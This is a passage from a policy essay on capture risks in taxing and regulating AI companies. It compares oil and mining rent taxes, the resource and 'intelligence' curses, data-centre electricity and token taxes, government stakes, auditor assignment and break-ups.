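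Oil companies and their allies in Congress repeatedly tried to repeal the tax. It raised nearly $55 billion from 1981 to 1983, which the Congressional Research Service considers an important reason that it survived. In 1987 it raised just $15 million, but the companies and the tax authority still had to do the paperwork. Congress repealed it in 1988, mainly because the oil price had fallen.

### Australia's mining tax

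Australia provides the closest test of whether a few companies can defeat a rent tax, although the tax was on mining rather than oil. Australia already had a resource rent tax on offshore petroleum, which took 40 percent of returns above about 11 percent. In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's government proposed a 40 percent Resource Super Profits Tax on mining, with a much lower threshold: it would apply to returns above the interest rate on government bonds. In return, the government would cover 40 percent of losses.

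In *Resource rent tax statement* (2010), the economist John Quiggin compared the designs and thought the new one more efficient. To see why, suppose a safe mine costs 100 and is certain to bring in 130 a year later. A risky mine also costs 100 and is equally likely to bring in 230 or nothing. The bond rate is 5 percent, and neither owner has another mine.

| Average receipts | Safe mine | Risky mine |
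|---|---|---|
| Before tax | 130 | 115 |
| After a tax like the one on petroleum | 122.4 | 91.2 |
| After the tax proposed in 2010 | 120 | 111 |

The petroleum design makes the risky mine a losing investment, because its owner pays 47.6 in tax after a success and receives nothing after a failure. Under the 2010 design, the owner pays 50 after a success and receives 42 after a failure, so the mine is still profitable on average. The owner of the safe mine prefers the petroleum design. Quiggin observed that companies confident of high profits had very vocally opposed the 2010 design, while the smaller miners that stood to gain from it had not supported the government.

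Mining companies spent about A$22 million on advertising against the tax, which the government expected to raise A$12 billion in its first two years. The governing Labor Party replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard on 24 June, partly because of the dispute over the tax. Eight days later, Gillard announced a weaker tax that the government had negotiated with the three largest companies involved, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

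The replacement covered only iron ore and coal, at an effective rate of 22.5 percent, and applied only to returns more than 7 percentage points above the bond rate. It also let companies deduct the market value of mines they already owned. If a mine cost 20 to build but is worth 100 because buyers expect it to earn rent, a deduction of 100 removes most of that rent from the tax. The deduction helped companies with valuable old mines most. Fortescue, a smaller iron ore company that had been left out of the talks, challenged the tax in court and lost.

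The new tax raised A$126 million in its first six months, compared with a forecast of A$2 billion for the full year. Lower iron ore prices were partly responsible for the shortfall. Tony Abbott's government had promised voters it would abolish the tax, and did so in 2014.

The 2010 negotiation fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture better than most of the AI cases. The companies sought the change and helped design it, and it moved money from the public to their shareholders. The repeal is a less clear case of capture, because voters had chosen a government that promised it. Part of the compromise is also defensible, since the original tax would have made taxpayers pay for 40 percent of failed mines. But that reason doesn't explain the deduction for old mines, which encouraged no new investment.

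Concentration helped the companies in the way Olson would have predicted. Three of them had enough at stake to pay for a campaign and could agree terms with a new prime minister in about a week. The miners that would have gained from the original tax were smaller and didn't organise.

### When the revenue disappears

A government can also collect a lot of rent and waste or steal it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series about AI and political power, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

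In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while President Teodoro Obiang's circle controlled the oil money. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that Riggs Bank in Washington had managed accounts worth up to $700 million for the country's government, officials and their families. American oil companies paid into one of these accounts, and Obiang was among those who could authorise withdrawals from it. Because the money came from only a few taxpayers, it was easy to collect but also easy to divert.

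Oman was not a democracy either, so good institutions can't be the whole explanation. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states share the money when they fear revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Without elections or a credible threat of revolt, a government has little reason to share.

Norway had elections and an effective bureaucracy before its oil revenue arrived. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that when companies found oil, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and working courts. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

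But Australia was also a stable democracy with a competent tax office. Its good institutions kept officials from stealing the money, but three companies still negotiated a lower bill. Norway had the further advantages of introducing its special tax when the industry was young and largely foreign, and of owning an oil company that could take over some of the work if others left. Australia tried to change the terms for companies that already employed many voters, and the largest of these companies were partly Australian.

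### The resource curse

The resource curse is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments or slower growth. One explanation focuses on rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resource rents instead of from taxing their citizens. Frankel explains in *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* (2026) that a government in control of oil doesn't need to raise tax revenue, so it has no need to foster democracy or a broad private economy.

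A government that taxes ten million workers needs them to be educated, healthy and reasonably willing to pay, while one that lives on revenue from three oil companies needs only the companies, a port and enough soldiers to protect them. In this account, relying on a few easily taxed companies strengthens a state's finances but weakens its citizens, because the government depends on them less.

The evidence is strongest for oil. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also links petroleum to violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

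Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the first of these findings. Earlier studies mostly compared different countries at the same time. Saudi Arabia, for example, has more oil than Denmark and is less democratic, but the two differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800 in the published version. They found no tendency for a country to become less democratic as it came to depend more on oil or minerals.

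Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced curse since about 1980. They argue this is because foreign companies took most of the rent until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of it and rulers could begin using it to stay in power.

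If that is right, the curse began when governments won the obsolescing bargain. The better a government is at taxing a few companies, the greater the danger to its citizens, unless they already have some control over how it spends the money. But Andersen and Ross describe an effect on autocracies that might otherwise have become democratic. Their finding is much weaker evidence that oil money can turn an established democracy into an autocracy.

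### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect AI to create a similar problem in rich countries, which they call the intelligence curse. Governments and companies invest in people partly because people produce taxes and profits. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that return disappears, and governments will get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI. Governments would then have less reason to pay for schools, and people without wages would have little power to demand them.

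They think AI's effect could be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to serve as soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could make governments less dependent on citizens for security and the legal system, as well as for taxes.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people work rather than replacing them, to spread control of it widely, and to strengthen democratic institutions. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly recommends cheap tools and widespread training. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that elections would probably not be enough and proposes permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*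 (2026) calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to help people who lose work. But it overstates the oil evidence by counting Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Many people reject the premise because they expect AI to automate parts of most jobs and create new ones, as earlier machines did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this view. If it is right, governments will still tax wages and need educated workers.

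One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* accepted the premise but objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. Drago and Laine replied by citing Terry Lynn Karl and others on how a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions, which supports the mechanism but doesn't provide a better comparison. Another reader thought that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more urgent dangers than the slow loss of economic power. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people matter less to the economy, but conceded that their essays discuss propaganda only briefly.

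The argument might also be weaker if AI makes food, medicine and housing very cheap, because even an indifferent government could then support everyone at little cost. Drago and Laine accept that this could leave people comfortable, but those people could still lose power.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar scenario as unlikely but catastrophic and considers competition policy a critical tool against it. He distinguishes the political power of AI companies, which depends on how well they can keep imitators out, from citizens' loss of leverage. A government could stop needing its workers even if hundreds of companies sold the AI that replaced them, so breaking up the largest companies would address only part of the problem.

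Tax from AI companies makes up a far smaller share of American government revenue than oil does in an oil state. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet paid about $18 billion in federal income tax in 2025, or about a third of 1 percent of federal revenue. Even if they had paid the full 21 percent rate, their share would have been less than 2 percent. The American government already depends on AI companies for investment and technology, but it is still far from depending on them for tax.

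### Where the comparison with oil fails

The strongest argument for taxing oil heavily is that companies can't move the deposits to another country. A letter from the Australia Institute, a research group, defended the 2010 mining tax because it shifted taxation from mobile capital to a less mobile base. An AI developer's most valuable assets are much easier to move. It can copy a model to another country in hours and may be able to assign the rights to a subsidiary there.

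Oil is also easier to value than the right to use a frontier model, which has no published world price. Crude is sold on a world market, and Norway has a public board that sets reference prices for tax purposes, so a company gains little by selling its oil cheaply to its own subsidiary. Oil companies also find and extract something they didn't create, whereas some of an AI company's profit is the reward for developing its model. A 78 percent tax that made no allowance for the cost of failed research would stop a lot of AI research.

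Data centres are only partly tied to their location. Their land, buildings and power connections can't be moved, much like an oil platform, but most of the money goes on the equipment inside, which the owner could move and will soon have to replace anyway.

This rapid replacement changes who has the advantage after the investment. Suppose an oil field and a data centre each cost 100. The field earns 15 a year for 20 years. The data centre earns 28 a year for five years, after which its owner must spend 80 on new chips to keep it running. After one year, the government introduces a tax of 10 a year on each. Both owners keep operating because they still earn money after the tax. The government collects 190 from the oil field over the next 19 years.

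The government collects only 40 in tax from the data centre before the chips need replacing. New chips would cost 80, but the 18 a year they would earn after tax is worth only about 72 at 8 percent interest, so the owner closes the data centre or lets it run down. Without the tax, the new chips would have been worth about 112, and the owner would have bought them.

A data-centre owner makes a large new investment every few years, so the host government has to keep offering terms the owner will accept. The owner's advantage is smaller when there are more chips than electricity to run them, as there were in Ohio, because a site with a working power connection is then valuable even without its chips. The advantage is larger when many countries have spare power.

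The host government may also depend on what the data centre produces. If an oil company leaves, another company can pump the remaining oil. If an AI developer withdraws its models, the country keeps an empty building, and its hospitals and ministries may lose software they use every day. The government can't nationalise the developer's technology by taking over the site.

Chip manufacturing is the part of the AI industry that most resembles oil. TSMC's factories in Taiwan cost billions of dollars each and take years to build, and the company would struggle to reproduce its workforce and suppliers elsewhere. Taiwan could probably tax TSMC's profits more heavily than most countries could tax a model developer's, although TSMC has to keep re-equipping its factories and has begun to build abroad.

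For most countries, though, the best time to bargain with an AI company is before it builds. An oil state could offer generous terms and raise the tax later, as Norway did. If a country tries this with data centres, the chips may be nearly worthless by the time it is ready to raise the tax, and the company may be choosing where to put the next ones.

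## Which tax and regulatory designs limit capture?

The safest designs leave companies few terms to negotiate and don't tie the government's income to one company's success. A tax on data centres' electricity comes close but raises little money. Public ownership could raise far more, but the government would then own part of the companies it regulates. Of the safeguards tried in other industries, the two with the best evidence are preventing companies from choosing their own inspectors and having a second authority check the first.

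The table compares the main designs by what they yield, the influence they give companies and the power they give officials.

| Design | Revenue or control | New influence for companies | New power for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tax | Small but steady revenue | Little, beyond threats to build elsewhere | Little |
| Tax on tokens or AI sales | Moderate revenue, even from companies without profits | Lobbying over definitions | Some, through exemptions |
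| Excess-profits tax | Large revenue, but only if rents last | Disputes over what counts as a normal profit | Some, through the same disputes |
| Public shareholding | Potentially very large revenue | A part-owner with a reason to protect them | A great deal, if the shares carry votes |
| Levy that funds a regulator | More staff and expertise | Threats to withhold or move the fees | Some independence from the legislature |
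| Separating layers | No revenue, but clearer accounts | Less than before, if the new companies want different things | A great deal during the break-up |

### Electricity taxes

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, began taxing their electricity in July 2026 at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls it the first tax of its kind. The tax lasts two years and can raise at most $600 million a year.

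Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use is hard to avoid because meters already measure that use. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that utilities collect the tax with their monthly bills, and that data centres also owe it on power they generate themselves. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications are exempt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026).

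A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year owes $9.6 million in tax. For a processor that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the tax is about 1.5 cents an hour, or less than 1 percent of a $2 hourly rental price. Few companies would move a data centre to avoid a charge that small.

The companies still did well out of the negotiations. They kept a sales tax exemption worth nearly $2 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That is roughly three times what the new tax can collect, because the state has to refund anything the tax raises above $600 million. Data centres reach that limit at an average draw of about 6.2 gigawatts, and if they use twice as much, the refunds halve the effective rate.

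Even so, Virginia got more than a state would by simply bidding for data centres. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the industry had protected its tax breaks by threatening to go elsewhere, but other states had begun to consider restrictions and even moratoriums. The companies' bargaining power fell even though the industry was as concentrated as before.

A federal tax would stop states from undercutting one another. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above 1 megawatt. Her office expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Techstrong IT (2026). That is about 2.5 percent of the federal income tax that ITEP calculates Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided in 2025.

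Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a similar tax, though in a May 2026 magazine column rather than a bill, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's September 2025 plan is vaguer. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* describes an AI Horizon Fund that leading AI companies would pay into, to help workers and strengthen infrastructure. Possible charges include those on heavy use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, and on AI windfalls, according to Capitol Releases. The fund would sit outside Congress's normal budget process, so a hostile legislature would find it harder to cut, but fewer people would check how officials spent the money.

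### Taxes on sales and tokens

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centres' sales. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a tax on operators' receipts at a low single-digit rate. A company like Meta uses its own data centres, so it may have no sales to tax. The largest operators would therefore owe tax on at least a minimum amount, which the tax authority would calculate from their costs plus a profit margin.

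Suppose a data centre costs $4 billion a year in equipment and $1 billion in wages, rent and electricity, and the margin is 20 percent. Its minimum receipts would be $6 billion, so at a 3 percent rate the operator would owe $180 million even if it had no outside customers. The staff would apply the same minimum where one very large customer uses more than half of a data centre, so a developer and its landlord couldn't reduce the tax by agreeing on an artificially low rent.

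This largely solves the problem of auditing trade inside an integrated company, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby for a lower margin. If the industry's costs were $100 billion, reducing the margin from 20 to 10 percent would save it $300 million a year. Companies would also have reasons to argue about the exemptions for internet infrastructure, companies' own small computing departments and small local operators. Most operators, but not the largest, would pay less on equipment from before 2024.

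Draft legislation that Wyden released on 23 October 2026 would deny data centres fast depreciation, research credits and a tax break for investing in poor areas, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would instead tax AI developers on their tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The bill reached the House on 6 August. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the tax would start at 2 percent of the value of a company's tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent, and the money would pay for public jobs.

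The bill has two measures because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way and could change its method to reduce the tax. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog quotes, that the second measure would prevent this. At the starting rates, the token measure matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. That could happen if the company sold AI cheaply as part of a bundle.

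Under a 3 percent tax on revenue, Anthropic would have owed about $510 million for the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. Developers that compete closely would have to pass most of this tax on to customers, many of which are businesses. *Future tax policy* (Korinek, 2026) argues that AI taxes should distinguish services for final consumers from productive investment. A tax on a household's chatbot works like a sales tax, but taxing the AI that a factory uses makes everything the factory produces more expensive.

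The design is weakest for open-weight models. Their developers often sell nothing, so under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. A tax official would have to decide why the company had adopted the model. Companies could easily give another reason, and officials could be strict with some and lenient with others.

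Some people in the industry favour a tax. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from models and said it was against his own economic interest. He may mean it, but a company that expects public anger also has a reason to prefer a small, predictable tax now. Roll Call quotes him advising billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

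All of these federal bills will lapse when the congressional term ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. People outside the companies also object. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development or send it abroad, though his colleague Josh Hawley called the idea of taxing the companies "not bad". In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what the tax is for.

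Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* recommends avoiding special taxes on AI and relying more on general consumption taxes. General taxes have an advantage against capture because nobody has to define a token or a data centre. But full expensing is also a general rule, and a few AI companies are among its largest beneficiaries.

### Excess-profits taxes

A tax on excess profits depends even more on definitions. During the Second World War, the United States let companies define normal profit as either their average profit before the war or a percentage of their invested capital. A frontier developer has no history of profits, so it would have to use the capital-based measure.

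Suppose a developer has spent $50 billion on chips and $50 billion on research, and the law treats a return of 8 percent as normal. If research counts as capital, the first $8 billion of annual profit is exempt from the tax, compared with $4 billion if it doesn't. At a tax rate of 50 percent, counting research as capital would save the company $2 billion a year, far more than any AI company spends on lobbying. The cash-flow tax described earlier avoids this dispute because nobody has to decide what a normal profit is.

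### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that a 5 percent annual dividend from the fund could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

That would take about $350 billion a year. Half of the American profit that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet made in 2025 was only $207 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet reliably profitable. The fund would probably have to sell shares or wait for profits to grow. Sanders's office also says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would owe nothing, but the public's half of the shares would lose as much value as the other half.

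Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a tax of this kind in a law journal. It has an advantage over a profit tax because a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on profits wherever the company books them, so moving a patent to Ireland doesn't reduce the value of the government's shares.

The threshold is less well designed. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, according to The Trusted Professional. A company worth $4 billion with $199 million in receipts would keep all its shares, but its owners could lose half of the company if receipts rose by $2 million. Some companies would stop growing or split their businesses to stay below the threshold.

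The bill gives officials much more power than any of the taxes would. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block companies' decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. If the commission decided by majority, four members could control half the votes in every large AI company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation.

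OpenAI has discussed a much smaller version. It proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and by July it was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion and reports that Sam Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. The plan is modeled on Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

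The talks became public days after the government delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the developers may want protection against regulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that a government with shares in OpenAI would be more likely to rescue the company if it failed financially. OpenAI's offer may be sincere, but a 5 percent stake would give the government a reason to favor the company.

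### Windfall clauses

A company could also promise in advance to give away part of any exceptional profit, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes. In the paper's illustration, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes 0.1 percent of world output. The share it gives away then rises in steps, to half of any profit above 10 percent of world output. Such profits are unlikely, so the promise has a low expected cost when a company makes it. The company might therefore agree to terms that it would later fight.

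A clause like this would raise no money in the future that Goldstein and Salib describe, where each of the four AI companies makes only 0.015 percent of world output in profit. It also depends on enforcement. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. In October 2025, before the cap had been tested, OpenAI removed it and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the shares instead, an exchange that may benefit the non-profit.

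### Government stakes in chip companies

In August 2025 the American government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chip company Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel was already due to receive. Axios reported in July 2026 that the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, so the stake was then worth over $40 billion. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a stake in IBM.

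Two weeks before the Intel deal, President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive resign. He dropped the demand, and *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* observes that the administration has backed Intel since it became a shareholder. It is hard to say which captured the other, because Intel gave up shares under pressure but gained protection.

The US government has also sought a share of chip companies' revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25 percent. Export licences are meant to keep dangerous technology from a rival, but a government that earns money from each one has a reason to approve sales it should refuse. Critics also pointed out that the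 Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### When the state profits from what it regulates

Suppose officials are deciding whether to delay a model for safety reasons, and the delay would reduce OpenAI's value by 10 percent. At the $852 billion valuation, a 5 percent government stake would lose $4.3 billion and a 50 percent stake would lose $42.6 billion.

Any tax on profits creates some of the same conflict. The government is already due 21 percent of OpenAI's future taxable profit, so a 5 percent stake would raise its share by only about four percentage points. But the profit tax applies to every company at the same rate, while a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour it over its rivals. Altman's suggestion that all the leading developers contribute equally is therefore better than a deal with OpenAI alone.

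The tobacco industry shows that depending on an industry's revenue can lead governments to protect it. American tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to make annual payments to most states, based partly on how many cigarettes they sold. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment. More than 30 states asked the court for a smaller bond, siding with a company they had sued a few years earlier. Yet governments have also taxed cigarettes heavily and increasingly restricted them, so dependence on the revenue doesn't always prevent regulation.

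Public ownership seems to weaken enforcement more directly. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public facilities broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to pay a penalty when they did.

An independent regulator can reduce favoritism toward companies that the state partly owns. Edwards and Waverman (2006) studied the fees that European telephone companies charged competitors for connecting to their networks. Regulators allowed higher fees where the state owned more of the main company, but the effect was smaller where the regulator was more independent of the government. If the United States takes shares in AI developers, it would be safer to hold non-voting shares in a fund that has no contact with the officials who approve models.

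### Who pays and chooses the inspectors

A levy on developers could pay for specialists that legislators won't fund, but the regulator may be afraid to lose its largest payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and some banks could switch regulators by changing their charters. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fees. A Senate investigation found that the agency had identified serious problems at the bank for years and done little about them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

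If a levy on five equal AI developers funded their regulator, each would provide 20 percent of its budget. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by fixing the levy in law and not letting developers choose a different regulator. The terms of the levy also matter. Drug companies have helped pay for American drug reviews since 1992, and in return the regulator accepted review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that medicines it approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

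Private regulators can also be captured if the companies they supervise can choose them. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), for example, proposes that a government set the goals and license private regulators, and that each developer be required to buy supervision from one of them. These regulators could pay better salaries than a government and adapt faster. But they could also compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

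The best evidence for a remedy comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that it was just under the limit. For about half of the factories, the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was under the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

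The Gujarat results suggest that when Illinois's audits of AI developers begin in 2028, the state should collect the audit fees and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment will work less well in AI than it did in Gujarat, because only a few firms may be able to audit a frontier model, and those firms may want other work from the developers they audit.

### Staff, contacts and second opinions

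In-house expertise makes officials less dependent on companies' advice. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that legislators in American states with less legislative staff and shorter sessions relied more on "model bills" from ALEC, a group that brings companies and conservative legislators together. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible, since a legislator with no staff still needs a text to introduce. An AI regulator would find it harder to hire staff than a legislature does, because developers can pay many times a government salary.

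Limits on moving between government and industry have mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job makes officials lenient. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. Law and Long (2011) found that between 1970 and 2006, state utility commissioners were less likely to go to work in the private sector where a law restricted their later employment, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. In AI, where expertise is scarcer, a long ban could leave the regulator more dependent on the companies. A short paid break, together with a rule against working on a prospective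 employer's cases, would carry less of that risk.

There is little direct evidence that publishing officials' meetings reduces capture. It would at least help outsiders test accusations about, for example, who persuaded the Treasury to loosen the minimum tax. The records would have to cover more than companies' own employees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) found that charities were more likely to comment on a proposed American rule, and to say something similar to a company's comment, after receiving money from that company's foundation. An official who reads both comments may think that two independent groups agree.

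Overlapping authorities can also check one another. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings each gave the same bank and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The study found no sign that state officials were seeking jobs in banking, and attributed much of the difference to their concern for the local economy. A second authority is therefore useful even when no official is corrupt.

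California, New York and Illinois each have to please local employers, but a company would need to persuade all three, as well as Washington, to capture AI regulation. This is an argument against the federal law that many AI companies want, which would override the states. Separate authorities duplicate work and sometimes set conflicting rules. They could share reports and tests, as bank supervisors do, while each keeps its own power to act on them.

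### Breaking up companies

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up America's private electricity industry, partly for political reasons. A few holding companies controlled most of the supply through layers of subsidiaries that state regulators couldn't follow. The companies fought the bill with a mass of telegrams to Congress, many sent in the names of people who hadn't agreed to it. The Act limited most groups to a single connected system, restricted dealings between subsidiaries and banned political contributions by the groups it covered. The number of holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958, and the utilities that remained were simple enough for states to regulate.

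The 1984 break-up of AT&T was less durable. It created seven regional telephone companies, which lobbied together for years to enter new markets. By the end of 2006, four of the seven had merged into one company, which had taken the name AT&T. The lobbying model in an earlier section also suggests that splitting five AI companies into ten would do little to weaken their influence.

Separating layers of the industry may limit capture more, because it can lead companies that would have lobbied together to oppose each other. Luigi Zingales has argued that the old American separation of commercial banks from investment banks had this effect. The two kinds of bank, and insurers, lobbied against one another until the barriers between them were removed, and then they began to lobby together. If Google had to separate its cloud business from its models, the model company would want a rule requiring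 equal access to cloud services, and the cloud company would oppose it. Both would probably still oppose a tax on electricity.

Separation would also preserve the places where government can practically tax and oversee the industry, since data centres would be just as large and chips just as easy to count. Auditors could use market prices for services that one division now sells to another. Sanders's bill would require a different separation, with large companies forced to split their AI businesses from everything else. That split would be hard to define at Google, which uses AI in search and advertising, and companies would lobby over the definition.

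Interoperability rules and public compute are less drastic measures that would reduce the government's dependence on the largest AI companies, though neither would do much to reduce those companies' lobbying. If interoperability rules let hospitals switch models quickly, a government can more easily suspend a dangerous one. Publicly owned chips would let independent researchers test companies' claims without asking a developer for access.

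### Taxing one layer and keeping the others competitive

A government could accept concentration in one layer of the AI industry, tax that layer, and use competition policy to keep the rest of the industry open. Chips are the obvious candidate. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes includes a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers, exporters or data-centre operators would pay.

Who bears such a tax depends on the market. Suppose the government charges $4,000 on each chip in the earlier example, which costs $10,000 to supply and sells for $30,000. If the designer is a monopolist and the demand curve is a straight line, its most profitable price rises to $32,000, so the designer and the buyer each bear half the tax. During a shortage, when the number of chips is fixed, buyers will pay no more than before and the designer bears all $4,000. If several designers competed and sold chips close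 to cost, buyers would bear nearly all of it. A 20 percent tax on the $20,000 of rent would raise the same $4,000 a chip without raising the price.

Concentration at one layer therefore means the tax costs everyone else less, but it also gives the government a stake in keeping that layer concentrated. If a tax on Nvidia's margins paid for a popular programme, the government would lose revenue whenever AMD or Google took customers from Nvidia. The states that defended Philip Morris were in a similar position. A government could limit the temptation to protect Nvidia by putting the revenue into a savings fund, as Norway does with its oil revenue, instead of promising it to a programme.

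An electricity tax has the advantage of depending on how much computing takes place rather than on who profits from it. Virginia would collect the same 1.1 cents from fifty competing data-centre owners as from five, through the same utilities. A country without chip designers could also collect it. But a tax that takes less than 1 percent of the price of computing can't capture much rent, and a rate high enough to do so would drive data centres to places with cheaper power. A government could use a modest electricity tax for steady revenue and a cash-flow tax to share in large profits, without owning any of the companies.
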